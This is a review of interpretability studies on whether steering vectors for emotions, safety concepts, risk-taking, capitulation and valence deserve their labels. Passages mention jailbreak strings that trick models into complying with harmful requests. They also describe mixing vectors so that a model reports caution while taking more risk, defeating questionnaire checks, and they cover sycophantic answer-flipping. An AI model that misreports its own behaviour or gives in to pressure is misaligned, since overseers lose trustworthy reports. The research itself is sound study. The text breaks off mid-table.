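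They also made "evil" vectors from three kinds of text: character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. To draft the example stories, they told an uncensored model that it was "an evil assistant", so the word was still used at an earlier step. Each of the three vectors could make the model more evil, but their cosines with one another were below 0.5. Using a different judge to select the continuations hardly changed the vectors, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.99. The kind of text also affected the kind of evil produced; the dialogue vector, for example, rarely produced sadism in this model. This is a version of Regnault's test, and the result casts some doubt on the label, because three vectors with the same name may well give different readings on the same text.

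### Stories that cannot name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic went further in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The prompt told Claude which emotion to portray. According to Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* (2026), it also banned the emotion word and "any direct synonyms of it". Claude had to convey the emotion through actions, sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation.

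The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point a story has usually established its emotion. If $\mu_e$ is the average over all the stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}$$

The contrast here is with the average of all the emotions. To remove differences that have nothing to do with emotion, the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. They found the main directions $p_1, p_2, \dots$ along which these varied, taking enough to cover half of the variance, and subtracted each emotion vector's component along them:

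$$v_e \leftarrow v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

A capable model seems to follow the ban on naming the emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B with new stories by Claude, read 300 of them, and found none that used its own emotion word or an obvious variant. In another replication, which Barenholtz describes, a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote the texts, and the researcher had to discard 493 of 1,300, almost all because they named an emotion. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) uses the same kind of ban to make 23 emotion vectors for a study of simulated legal testimony.

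The vectors don't simply detect the emotion word. When Hollowell ran them on ordinary documents containing the word, the highest reading fell on it only 6.1% of the time. But the writer is still given the word as a topic, so banning it from the story doesn't test whether the 171 words on the list are the right categories for the model.

### The vocabulary around a missing word

Taking out a word leaves the words that usually appear near it. Sofroniew and colleagues' example for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. Barenholtz tested how much such vocabulary reveals about the emotion, using static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector that reflects the words that tend to occur around it. Barenholtz averaged the embeddings of the words in each story, which ignores word order and context, and made emotion directions from these averages.

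The stories came from the Qwen replication and covered 12 emotions. In the table, AUC is the chance that a story about a given emotion scores higher than a story about a different emotion.

| Direction | AUC on new topics | Stories matched to the right emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Made from the stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| Made from the emotion word alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 8% |

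The most informative result is in the middle row, where a direction made only from the banned words can often distinguish stories that don't contain them. Success at telling the stories apart is therefore weak evidence that a model represents emotions as anything more than groups of associated words. Barenholtz does not conclude that models represent emotions only in this way, and notes that this baseline cannot address the steering results.

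Hollowell's results suggest that the model's layers add to the emotional structure in its token embeddings. Across 45 emotions, the correlation between the main dimension of the emotion vectors and human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) rose from 0.48 before the first layer to 0.72 about two thirds of the way through the model. The correlation between the second dimension and ratings of arousal (how agitated or energetic an emotion is) rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Much of the valence structure is therefore already in the embeddings of individual tokens, while most of the arousal structure develops later.

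A vector can even steer a model towards a word missing from the text used to make it. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, asked models to guess a word from clues. One list was "money, finance, teller, account", which suggests "bank", and the other was "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which suggests "treasury". They discarded any list that contained either answer or a near-synonym. Vectors made from the remaining lists still pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards the unnamed target words. On a scale from 0 to 2, the shift averaged 1.28 for sentences that already suited the target, 0.66 for sentences that suited the other word, and 0.18 for unrelated ones. But these prompts explicitly asked for a word and the emotion stories do not, so the result shows only that leaving a word out of the text doesn't guarantee that it is absent from the vector.

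### Who wrote the stories

Which model writes the stories can also change the result. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They then used each set of stories to make vectors in both models and compared the two main dimensions with human ratings. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

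| Model studied | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's roughly doubled the arousal correlation or more than doubled it, while changing the model under study made little difference. If van der Ben and colleagues had used only Apertus's stories, they might have concluded that neither model represents arousal clearly. They suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical signs of arousal, but haven't checked. The paper's discussion gives the arousal correlations for Gemma's stories as 0.43 or more, but its detailed results include the 0.41.

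Sofroniew and colleagues reported 0.66 for arousal in Claude, close to Hollowell's 0.67. But when Hollowell repeated the analysis with only the 45 emotions that had human ratings, the second dimension no longer matched arousal, so Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated.

Valence is much more robust, and researchers have also found a good-or-bad direction in a maze task without using trait words. But van der Ben and colleagues used people's ratings of English words, so agreement with those ratings has the same weakness as agreement with the Big Five.

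### Pairs instead of single concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extended the method to 1,036 concepts related to AI safety, using about two million stories. They argue that a direction depends on both the concept and what the researcher compares it with, so a single word such as "calm" does not define a direction.

To see why, suppose activations contain only two numbers, pleasantness and agitation. Calm stories average (1, −1), anxious stories average (−1, 1), and sad, lonely and bored stories all average (−1, −1). The mean of the five emotions is (−0.6, −0.6). Three possible "calm" vectors are then

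$$\text{calm} - \text{mean} = (1.6,\,-0.4), \qquad \text{calm} - \text{anxious} = (2,\,-2), \qquad \text{calm} - \text{bored} = (2,\,0)$$

The first is mostly a pleasantness vector, because most of the other emotions on the list are unpleasant, and adding more emotions would change it. The second combines pleasantness and a lack of agitation equally, and the third is unrelated to agitation.

Scherbakov and colleagues therefore define each direction by a concept and its opposite, such as "compassion vs cruelty". For each pair, they wrote a sentence or two of guidance with help from language models. A language model then invented a situation and wrote two stories about it, one for each side, with the same characters and setting. Each side has 1,000 stories, spread over five languages, ten genres and two writer models. The vector is the difference in means between the two sides.

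This makes labels more accurate, since "compassion rather than cruelty" describes the whole comparison instead of half of it. Because each pair shares a situation, it also cancels out differences in topic that Sofroniew and colleagues could only partly remove. But the researchers still chose both ends of every pair, and the writer gets guidance on how the two should differ.

### Reliability and the label

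Scherbakov and colleagues tested the vectors in several ways, mainly on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Check | Result | Where the concept's name or description enters |
|---|---|---|
| Compare vectors from separate halves of the stories | Cosine of 0.994–0.995 | Writing the stories |
| Classify stories in an unseen language | AUC of 0.997–0.999 | Writing the stories |
| Classify stories in an unseen genre | AUC of 0.999–1.000 | Writing the stories |
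| Classify stories by an unseen writer | AUC of 0.993–0.998 | Writing the stories |
| Find examples in real chats and web pages | Judge accepted 49–54% of candidates | Writing the stories and judging |
| Steer answers to neutral prompts | Average score of 1.18–1.27 out of 2 | Writing the stories and judging |

The first four checks show that a vector is reliable by ruling out that it is an accident of a few stories or of English prose. But every story follows the same guidance, so an unwanted difference could appear in every language and genre. For example, if compassionate characters always spoke gently, a gentleness vector could pass all four checks.

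Classification is also an easy test to pass, because quite different directions can sort the same stories well. Vectors from only eight stories per side separated new stories with a typical AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two such vectors for the same pair had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

Real text tests the label more directly, because nobody wrote it to illustrate the concept. For each side of each pair, the researchers took the 128 highest-scoring texts from a sample of 128,000 and marked the passages with the strongest readings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then judged whether the marked passages expressed the concept. Its prompt included the names of both concepts and the same guidance that the story writer had received. The acceptance rate of about half is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would accept passages selected by a vector for a similar concept.

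Similar concepts are a serious problem here. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for "warmth vs coldness" has a cosine of 0.943 with the one for "empathy vs indifference". By the formula used earlier, the part specific to each vector holds only about 3% of its squared length, compared with about 6% for the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues show that sampling noise can't explain the difference between such similar vectors. But that doesn't show that the vectors have different effects, and the steering tests don't show it either, because the judge scored each answer only for the concept that the researchers were steering towards.

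Some of their published examples also fit the labels poorly. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards "calm" and away from "fear", an answer about the future began "I'm excited to share" and predicted a collaborative and innovative journey. A reader who didn't know the label would probably call this optimistic, though the pairs were meant to prevent such confusion with pleasantness. In another experiment, the researchers added strings of apparent nonsense to harmful requests to trick models into complying. In Llama, the ten largest changes in the readings included a shift towards "preference-model gaming", which is at least related to safety, but also shifts from "inclusive design" to "exclusive design" and from "guilt" to "innocence".

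The same experiment also measured the effect of steering without using the concepts' names. A separate evaluator rated how harmful Qwen's answers to these requests were, from 0 to 1. Steering with safety-related vectors lowered the average from 0.527 to 0.079, while random directions lowered it to 0.377. This is good evidence that the vectors usefully affect behaviour, but weaker evidence for their individual labels, because 0.079 is an average over five vectors with different names.

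Another check changes only a number in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose of Tylenol that a user claimed to have taken and checked whether the vectors responded before the model replied. Scherbakov and colleagues repeated this with two more drugs and used a rising number of steps walked as a control. Some vectors responded more strongly as the doses rose but hardly changed with the steps, so they weren't just tracking larger numbers. But Scherbakov and colleagues selected the two vectors in each model that responded most strongly out of all 1,036. To test the label "fear", they would have had to choose the "fear" vector in advance.

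### Masking the words that give a story away

In the median pair, no story contains the name of the concept it illustrates, but related words are common. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one. A classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases separated the two sides of a typical pair with an AUC of 0.986. The vectors also took more stories to stabilize when the two sides used similar words, as with truthfulness and lying, which suggests that much of the signal comes from vocabulary.

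Steering makes the model use these words more often. For 20 pairs, Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 words most typical of the target concept's stories and counted them in Qwen's output. They made up 1.87% of the words without steering, and 2.26%, 2.83% and 3.99% at three increasing strengths. At the highest strength, their share rose for all 20 pairs. The vectors may partly represent vocabulary, but a model that became more apologetic would also say "sorry" more often. Pairs with larger increases tended to have higher steering scores, but the correlation was only 0.36.

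Scherbakov and colleagues also tried removing the words, as other researchers have done with wording cues in risk-taking vectors. For ten pairs, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side throughout the stories with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". They then made new vectors in Qwen and compared them with the originals. As a control, they replaced 60 other words.

| Concept | Cosine after masking distinctive words | Cosine after masking other words |
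|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Empathy for the vulnerable | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Excessive validation | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Self-preservation | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Unit and dimensional analysis | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Self-care | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| AI as co-author | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Legalism | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Universalism | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Utilitarian push | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that most of the vectors capture the concept and not only its typical vocabulary. The experiment shows that no small set of words produces these directions, except perhaps for "utilitarian push". But masking 60 words leaves thousands of others, and Barenholtz's results suggest that many of those carry the same associations. Also, most of the cosines between the original and masked vectors are only about as high as the 0.943 between "warmth" and "empathy", so masking could have moved a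 vector as far as a neighbouring concept.

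## Risk-taking: trait descriptions against the model's own choices

Masking words changes the text used to make a vector, but a judge still reads the model's output to decide whether the vector works. Some traits allow a stricter test. For example, if a model describes itself as a risk-taker, a researcher can offer it a gamble and see what it chooses.

Two earlier papers had given reasons to expect a mismatch. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), prompts that told models to be agreeable raised their self-rated agreeableness but didn't consistently change their behaviour. The questionnaires might have been at fault, since psychologists designed them for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore used 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily. The models' answers still correlated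 at only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour.

However, a questionnaire and a task use different prompts, which might put a model in different states. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added the same vector to the model's activations during both. They built vectors in nine ways, some from descriptions of risk-takers and some from the model's own decisions, so their study also shows how much the results depend on starting from the trait word.

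### Two gambles and two questionnaires

The Columbia Card Task has 32 face-down cards, and the player knows how many of them lose. Each winning card adds points, while a losing card ends the round with a large penalty. The model has to say in advance how many cards, $k$, it would turn over. Kocielnik and colleagues read off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer and compute

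$$\text{risk score} = \log P(k > 16) - \log P(k \le 16)$$

A score of 0 means the model has a 50% chance of choosing more than half the cards. The Balloon Analogue Risk Task is similar. Each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. The model outputs the number of times it would pump.

One questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent would be to do 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races. The other, the BFI-44, measures the Big Five traits and has no questions about risk. To get a risk score from it, the researchers used a profile of human risk-takers, who tend to be high in openness and extraversion and low in the other three traits.

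### Where the nine vectors came from

The methods fall into four families, which Kocielnik and colleagues tried on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Number of methods | Example of what the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Telling the model to flip as many cards as possible, or very few |
| Own choices | 2 | Situations where the model would turn over more cards, or fewer |
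| Risk descriptions | 3 | Someone who seeks thrills, or someone who avoids them |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | Someone outgoing and careless, or someone reserved and organised |

The own-choice vectors use no trait description at all. For the simpler of the two methods, the researchers showed the model 32 versions of the card game, with different numbers of losing cards and different gains and losses. For each version they worked out how many cards the model would turn over on average:

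$$E[k] = \sum_{k=0}^{32} k\,P(k)$$

They ranked the games by this number and recorded the activation just before the model answered. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the top 16 and bottom 16 games. For the second method, they trained a classifier on 60 games to separate the two groups. They also applied both methods to the balloon task.

Here researchers sort the games by how the model played them, and use the trait word only to choose the task and name the result. The two groups of games probably also differ in how dangerous they are, because a sensible player turns over more cards when fewer of them lose. The vector could therefore represent "this game is fairly safe" rather than a willingness to accept danger.

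One of the risk-description methods is a simplified version of the persona vector recipe. It used twelve fixed questions, originally written to bring out the Big Five, and had no judge to discard unsuitable answers, such as some of OLMo-3-7B's replies that an AI has no free time. A poor result for this vector is therefore weaker evidence against the full recipe.

### Random directions as a yardstick

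Adding almost any vector disturbs a model. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the outcome under study by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. A researcher whose only comparison was the unsteered model could mistake this disturbance for an effect of the trait.

Kocielnik and colleagues made eight random directions for each model and added them at the same layers and doses as the real vectors. They measured each vector's swing, the score with the vector added minus the score with it subtracted, and divided it by the standard deviation of the random directions' swings. A vector "clears the control" if its swing is more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. With only eight random directions, 3.5 is the standard statistical threshold for a 99% range.

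A test against zero would have been too lenient. The researchers averaged each result over 20 combinations of prompt, layers and vector construction, and with that many measurements even a change of a fraction of a card would be statistically significant. The units also make the models easier to compare, because some models react more strongly to every vector, even random ones. This adjustment did not work for DOSPERT, so its results pooled across models are the least certain.

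*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also used stricter controls, including vectors made from shuffled labels and random vectors chosen to disrupt unrelated answers as much as the real ones did. The real vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while the effects of all the controls stayed near zero. The paper adds that this does not show that a direction is the only representation of the behaviour. The result also does not show that the direction has the right name, since a vector for a rival trait could pass the same controls.

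### What the models said and what they did

Kocielnik and colleagues call each combination of method, model and test a cell. The swings below are in the units just described, so any swing under 3.5 is within the range that random directions produce.

| Family | Behavioural cells that cleared the control | Median swing, behaviour | Median swing, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
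| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of trait description cleared the control in none of 40 tests of behaviour but in 31 of 40 tests of self-report. Vectors from the model's own choices showed almost the reverse pattern. Even at up to eight times the usual steering strength, the trait-description vectors had an average effect on behaviour of no more than 1.3 units. Some of them made Qwen2.5-7B more cautious in the card game.

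The own-choice vectors had an advantage because they came from activations at the point of decision, where the researchers later measured behaviour, whereas most of the trait-description vectors came from neutral text. To check whether this explained the split, Kocielnik and colleagues put the same descriptions and instructions into the system prompt instead of using vectors. Prompting was typically about eleven times as strong as steering at the usual dose. Behaviour made up a median of 15% of the combined effect of the trait descriptions, against 51% for the task instructions. Trait descriptions can therefore change behaviour a little, which "0 of 40" might hide, but they mainly change what the model says about itself, whether used in prompts or as vectors.

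### Removing twelve shortcuts

Task instructions seem to be the exception, since they affected both behaviour and self-report. But telling a model to flip as many cards as possible prompts it to give a large number as well as to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this with twelve "shortcut" directions for surface features of the tasks and questionnaires. One contrasts "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction about few cards, and another contrasts a statement about counting 47 books with one about counting 2. Others capture the format of a rating scale, or agreement with the questionnaire's own items.

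They then subtracted each steering vector's components along the shortcut directions, much as Sofroniew and colleagues removed the main directions of neutral dialogue from their emotion vectors. The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on behaviour (95% interval 69–80%). The task-instruction vectors kept only 32% (18–47%), and this remaining effect did not exceed the control's at any dose. They kept more of their effect on self-report, about 65%. Without the shortcuts, a vector made from task instructions therefore acts much like one made from a trait description.

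Most of the loss came from removing the two directions for large quantities. Removing only those two left 43% of the instructions' behavioural effect, while removing the one for rating format left all of it. The "many cards" direction by itself also had a larger effect on the card game (2.9 in risk-score units) than the vector from the instruction to take maximum risks (1.9).

The shortcuts made up very little of the vectors they affected. In one case, removing 5% of a task-instruction vector's length removed 59% of its effect. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' vectors for social norms, a component with 15.4% of the squared length produced 96.3% of the push towards the old answer letter. A low cosine between a vector and a suspected confound is therefore weak evidence that the confound doesn't matter.

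Quantity may not be just a shortcut, though, because choosing a larger number is the only way to take more risk in both games. The subtraction may therefore have removed part of what risk-taking means there. A researcher could separate risk from quantity by asking how many cards the model would leave face down. A vector for risk should then lower the answer, while a vector for large numbers should raise it.

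The subtraction also does not address the most obvious rival explanation, that the own-choice vectors represent how dangerous a particular game is, because none of the twelve directions represents that danger.

### What the label "risk-seeking" would need

Suppose a researcher makes a vector from descriptions of thrill-seekers, steers a model with it, and finds that the model describes itself as bold and adventurous. By the usual standard, the researcher would call the vector "risk-seeking". The results above suggest that the model's self-description is very weak evidence of whether it would gamble with a client's money, so "describes itself as a risk-taker" would be a more accurate label.

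This problem matters more for traits that people recognise mainly from decisions, such as caution, honesty under pressure or, in an AI agent, malice. Flattery is less affected because a written answer that flatters the user is itself an example of the behaviour.

Even "describes itself as a risk-taker" may be too specific a name for some of these vectors. The texts used to build the simplified persona vector described the risk-seeker as spontaneous and disorganised, yet steering with that vector raised self-reported scores on all five traits, including conscientiousness. Steering seems to have made the models endorse personality traits in general.

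The directions for saying and doing are separate enough that researchers can set them against each other. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed an own-choice vector $B$ with a trait-description vector $S$:

$$v = (1-\beta)\,B \pm \beta\,S$$

where $\beta$ ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and the result was rescaled. With a plus sign, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's internals could thus make it report more caution while taking more risk, and a questionnaire would give false reassurance.

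### Whether own-choice vectors deserve the name

The label "risk-seeking" doesn't suit the own-choice vectors either, because they barely work outside the game they came from. On the other task they kept 7% of their effect (95% interval 3–13%). For example, one vector from the balloon task changed the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03.

This also counts against the idea that the vectors simply push the model towards large numbers, because a larger number means more risk in both games. The vectors seem to represent something specific to one game, and the evidence supports little more than the description "turns over more cards in the Columbia Card Task".

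The everyday word "risk-taking" may be part of the problem. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another, but their behaviour in different risk tasks agreed only weakly. If risk-taking isn't a single trait in people, there is less reason to expect a single direction for it in a model.

It is also hard to say how general the split is, because the experiment covers one trait and four fairly small models, and each model makes isolated decisions without seeing whether it won or lost. The balloon results are less reliable than the card results, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on the kind of answer the balloon score counts.

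In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had models play many rounds on a slot machine that loses players money on average. They made a vector by subtracting activations in low-bet rounds from those in high-bet rounds. Adding it changed how much both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B wagered, more clearly in Gemma. They also trained classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would go bankrupt. The classifiers used nearly perpendicular directions in three different games, which is further reason to label such directions narrowly, although the simple differences in mean activations shared a small component across games.

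In an earlier study, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) found wider effects. They asked Gemma-2-9B to choose between two gambles, kept the one it chose, replaced the other at random, and repeated this 3,000 times. They used the chosen gambles to map the model's preferences, then used regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted its preference for each gamble.

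Steering with the vector derived from the model's behaviour changed its choices between gambles with different stakes, its ratings of 150 real-world risks, and its comments on those risks. A vector made by contrasting a list of words such as "danger" and "gamble" with a list such as "safety" and "certainty" hardly changed the choices. As in the later study, the model's behaviour was a better basis for steering its decisions than the trait's vocabulary.

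Two features of the study weaken the evidence from this transfer. Zhu and colleagues picked the best layer separately for choices (layer 39) and ratings (layer 8), so they used the same method but a different direction for each. In Kocielnik and colleagues' models, most vectors had almost nothing in common with their counterparts eight layers away. Zhu and colleagues also fitted the regression to how appealing a gamble was to the model, so the direction might represent appeal in general rather than risk. Increasing the appeal of every option could make a model choose more gambles and also call theft "a slightly more minor offense", as Gemma did when steered towards risk.

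### A direction for giving in

Comparing different card games doesn't show whether a vector reflects the model's choice or the situation that prompted it. Comparing different choices in the same situation would be better. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) came closer to this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

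Aamir and Bin Adil asked eight models trivia questions and then pushed back in four ways: by expressing doubt, citing an authority, sounding disappointed, or mentioning what other people think. For some questions, a model switched to a wrong answer after one kind of pushback (a flip) and kept its answer after another (a hold). They took the difference in means between flips and holds for each of these questions, then averaged the differences, so the difficulty and topic of the question cancel out.

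Before testing what a direction does, they checked how well it could tell flips from holds on a question they had left out when making it. They required an AUC of at least 0.70 and a better score than shuffled labels gave. All three models with 7 billion or more parameters passed, but none of the smaller ones did, in line with their earlier paper, *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026).

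They then removed the direction from the activations at every layer while the model ran and counted flips on new questions. They did this in three models, including one that had failed the check.

| Model | AUC | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
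| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only removing the direction that best separated flips from holds had a clear effect, and about three quarters of the flips still remained. In the smallest model, the direction beat the shuffled labels, but removing it had no detectable effect. A researcher who tested only for statistical significance could therefore have reported a capitulation direction in that model.

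Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a direction decodes a behaviour predicts whether the model uses that direction. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three directions, each in a different model. Qwen2.5-14B passed the check with 0.720 and could have been a fourth case, but they postponed that test to save money. Their negative control was the weak direction in the 1.5B model, so they didn't show what removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B would do.

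The comparison is not perfectly matched either. Each question came with each kind of pushback only once, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of pushback, and the direction could partly represent the user's wording. As a check, a separate direction was computed within each kind of pushback, and these directions all pointed at least somewhat the same way. In Qwen2.5-7B, though, the cosines between them ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, so their similarity may be modest.

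"Capitulation" may also cover more than one behaviour. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven leading models with about 760,000 controlled replays of exchanges in which a user challenges the model's answer. The models most affected by a user who asserted the opposite answer were not generally those most affected by a user who only expressed doubt. Huang and Zhang also object to measures that treat a model correcting its own mistake the same as a model giving up a right answer.

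The label "capitulation" could be tested directly by removing the direction and measuring how often the model still corrects its wrong answers after pushback. The removal experiment counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly. If the direction represented a general readiness to change answers, removing it would reduce those flips just as well, but it would also stop the model from correcting its mistakes. In ordinary use, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 19.4% of its wrong answers after pushback, so a fall could be measured. If corrections fell along with flips, "changes its answer" would be a better name.

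## A good-or-bad outcome direction found without trait words

Making vectors from a model's own gambles required the trait word only for picking the game and naming the result. Researchers have taken a similar approach to valence, or how good or bad a state is. They put a model in a simple game and compare its activations when things go well and when they go badly, instead of collecting happy and unhappy texts.

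In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026), Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov trained several models to navigate a text maze using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Landing on one emoji earned a reward and landing on another earned a punishment, and neither emoji had pleasant or unpleasant associations. They then made one vector from moves that ended in reward and another from those that ended in punishment. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for valence in language models, that adding the punishment vector made a model's answers more negative in tone, lowered its confidence and caused loops of self-doubt in its reasoning. Han and colleagues say that the two vectors form an axis of "functional welfare", an estimate of how well the system is doing relative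 to its goals.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested whether a direction of this kind deserves the label "valence".

### A maze with a wind

In their version, the model makes 15 moves in a maze of 11 by 11 tiles. The instructions say that an ice cream adds 15 points, a cupcake subtracts 15 and no other tile changes the score. During the game, a wind carries the model to one of the two, and the model cannot avoid it.

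Each maze comes in four versions, because the wind can be good or bad and the game may or may not announce it. An announcement says that in three steps a strong wind will carry the model to the ice cream, or to the cupcake. In the main comparisons, the game also reports the change in score after the wind, either as a number (+15 or −15) or as a sentence.

Li and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector between activations after good winds and activations after bad winds. They used no generator to write texts from a trait description and no judge to score answers for the trait. The model outputs only north, east, south or west, so a program can count how often an intervention changes its choice.

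### Predictions that could fail

A direction that separates good winds from bad ones might represent something much narrower than valence, such as the plus sign in "+15". Following Cronbach and Meehl, Li and colleagues therefore worked out what else ought to be true if the direction measures the valence of the outcome:

- The reading should be the same whether the model learns the outcome from a number or from a sentence.
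- It should also be the same whether or not the model knew about the outcome in advance.
- After an announcement, the gap between good and bad readings should grow as the wind approaches, because a reward is worth more the sooner it comes.
- The reading should help to predict how many points are still to come.
- The model's moves should depend on the direction.

### The same outcome in different words

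To test the predictions about wording and history, Li and colleagues made a direction from one kind of game and used it to separate good and bad outcomes in another. They measured how much of the signal survived:

$$\text{signal kept} = \frac{\text{AUC on the other kind of game} - 0.5}{\text{AUC on the same kind of game} - 0.5}$$

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For example, a direction that Li and colleagues made from announced games in Qwen3-4B had an AUC of 0.830 on new announced games and 0.580 on unannounced ones. Its margin over guessing fell from 0.330 to 0.080, so it kept 24% of that margin.

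| Made from → tested on | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number → sentence | 87% | 87% | 161% | 97% |
| Sentence → number | 69% | 88% | 37% | 83% |
| Announced → unannounced, score change given as a number | 24% | 30% | 34% | 55% |
| Announced → unannounced, score change given as a sentence | 25% | 26% | 68% | 71% |

The prediction about wording does fairly well. A direction made from games with numbers keeps at least 87% of its signal on games with sentences, so it can't just be detecting a plus sign. Transfer the other way is less reliable, especially in Gemma. (Gemma's 161% means that its direction worked better on sentences than on the numbers it came from, but both signals were weak.)

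The prediction about history fails, because a direction made from announced games loses much of its signal on unannounced ones. This happens even though the model has just read the same statement about its score in both kinds of game, and a separate check showed that every model understood the statement.

Part of that loss in the two Qwen models occurs because unannounced outcomes are harder to separate, even with a direction made from unannounced games. When a number indicated Qwen3-4B's score change, such a direction reached only 0.670 on new games. Measured against that result, the announced direction keeps 47% of the available signal instead of 24%. The same calculation raises the figure for Qwen3-8B from 30% to 51%, but lowers it for GPT-oss-20B from 55% to 48%, because that model's unannounced outcomes were slightly easier to separate than its announced ones. In Gemma, the announced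 direction does as well on unannounced games as a direction made from them, though both signals are weak. Because the other three models still show a loss, the announcement seems to change which direction separates their outcomes.

Li and colleagues also edited the transcripts of announced games in Qwen3-4B. They swapped the announcements between a good game and its bad twin, left every move as it was, and compared the gap between good and bad readings before the edit ($D_0$) and after it ($D_e$):

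$$f = 1 - \frac{D_e}{D_0}$$

A value of 0 means the gap did not change, 1 means it vanished, and 2 means it fully reversed. Swapping the announcements gave 1.09, while swapping the reports of where the wind had put the model gave only 0.18.

This is weaker evidence that the reading depends on history than it looks, because the games never showed the change in score. The report after the wind gave only coordinates, so only the announcement indicated whether the outcome was good or bad, and a valence direction ought to respond to it. Swapping the announcements in games where the model later sees "+15" would be more informative.

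### Anticipation and future reward

Economists and designers of reinforcement learning systems often discount a future reward by a constant factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, 15 points are worth $15 \times 0.95^3 \approx 12.9$ three steps away and 14.25 one step away. If the direction measures anticipated value, the gap between its readings for good and bad outcomes should widen at roughly this rate as the outcome gets closer.

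The gap grew between the announcement and the wind in three of the four models, by 0.15 standard deviations in Qwen3-4B, 0.41 in Qwen3-8B and 0.12 in GPT-oss-20B. In those three, a discounted curve fitted the readings better than a constant. In Gemma, the gap shrank by 0.67 standard deviations. Qwen3-4B showed no clear growth when given six steps' notice instead of three.

The direction had almost no link to future reward. Li and colleagues predicted the points still to come from the model's position, the turn, its progress and a measure of surprise, then checked how much the direction added. They had decided beforehand that it should account for at least 10% of the variance that the full prediction explained, but it accounted for less than 4% in every model.

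### Steering against removal

Li and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B's moves depend on the direction. They measured how far a bad announcement shifts the model's activations along it, then added a shift of the same size in games without an announcement. The table compares the effect of this added shift with that of real announcements.

| Change | Moves that differ |
|---|---|
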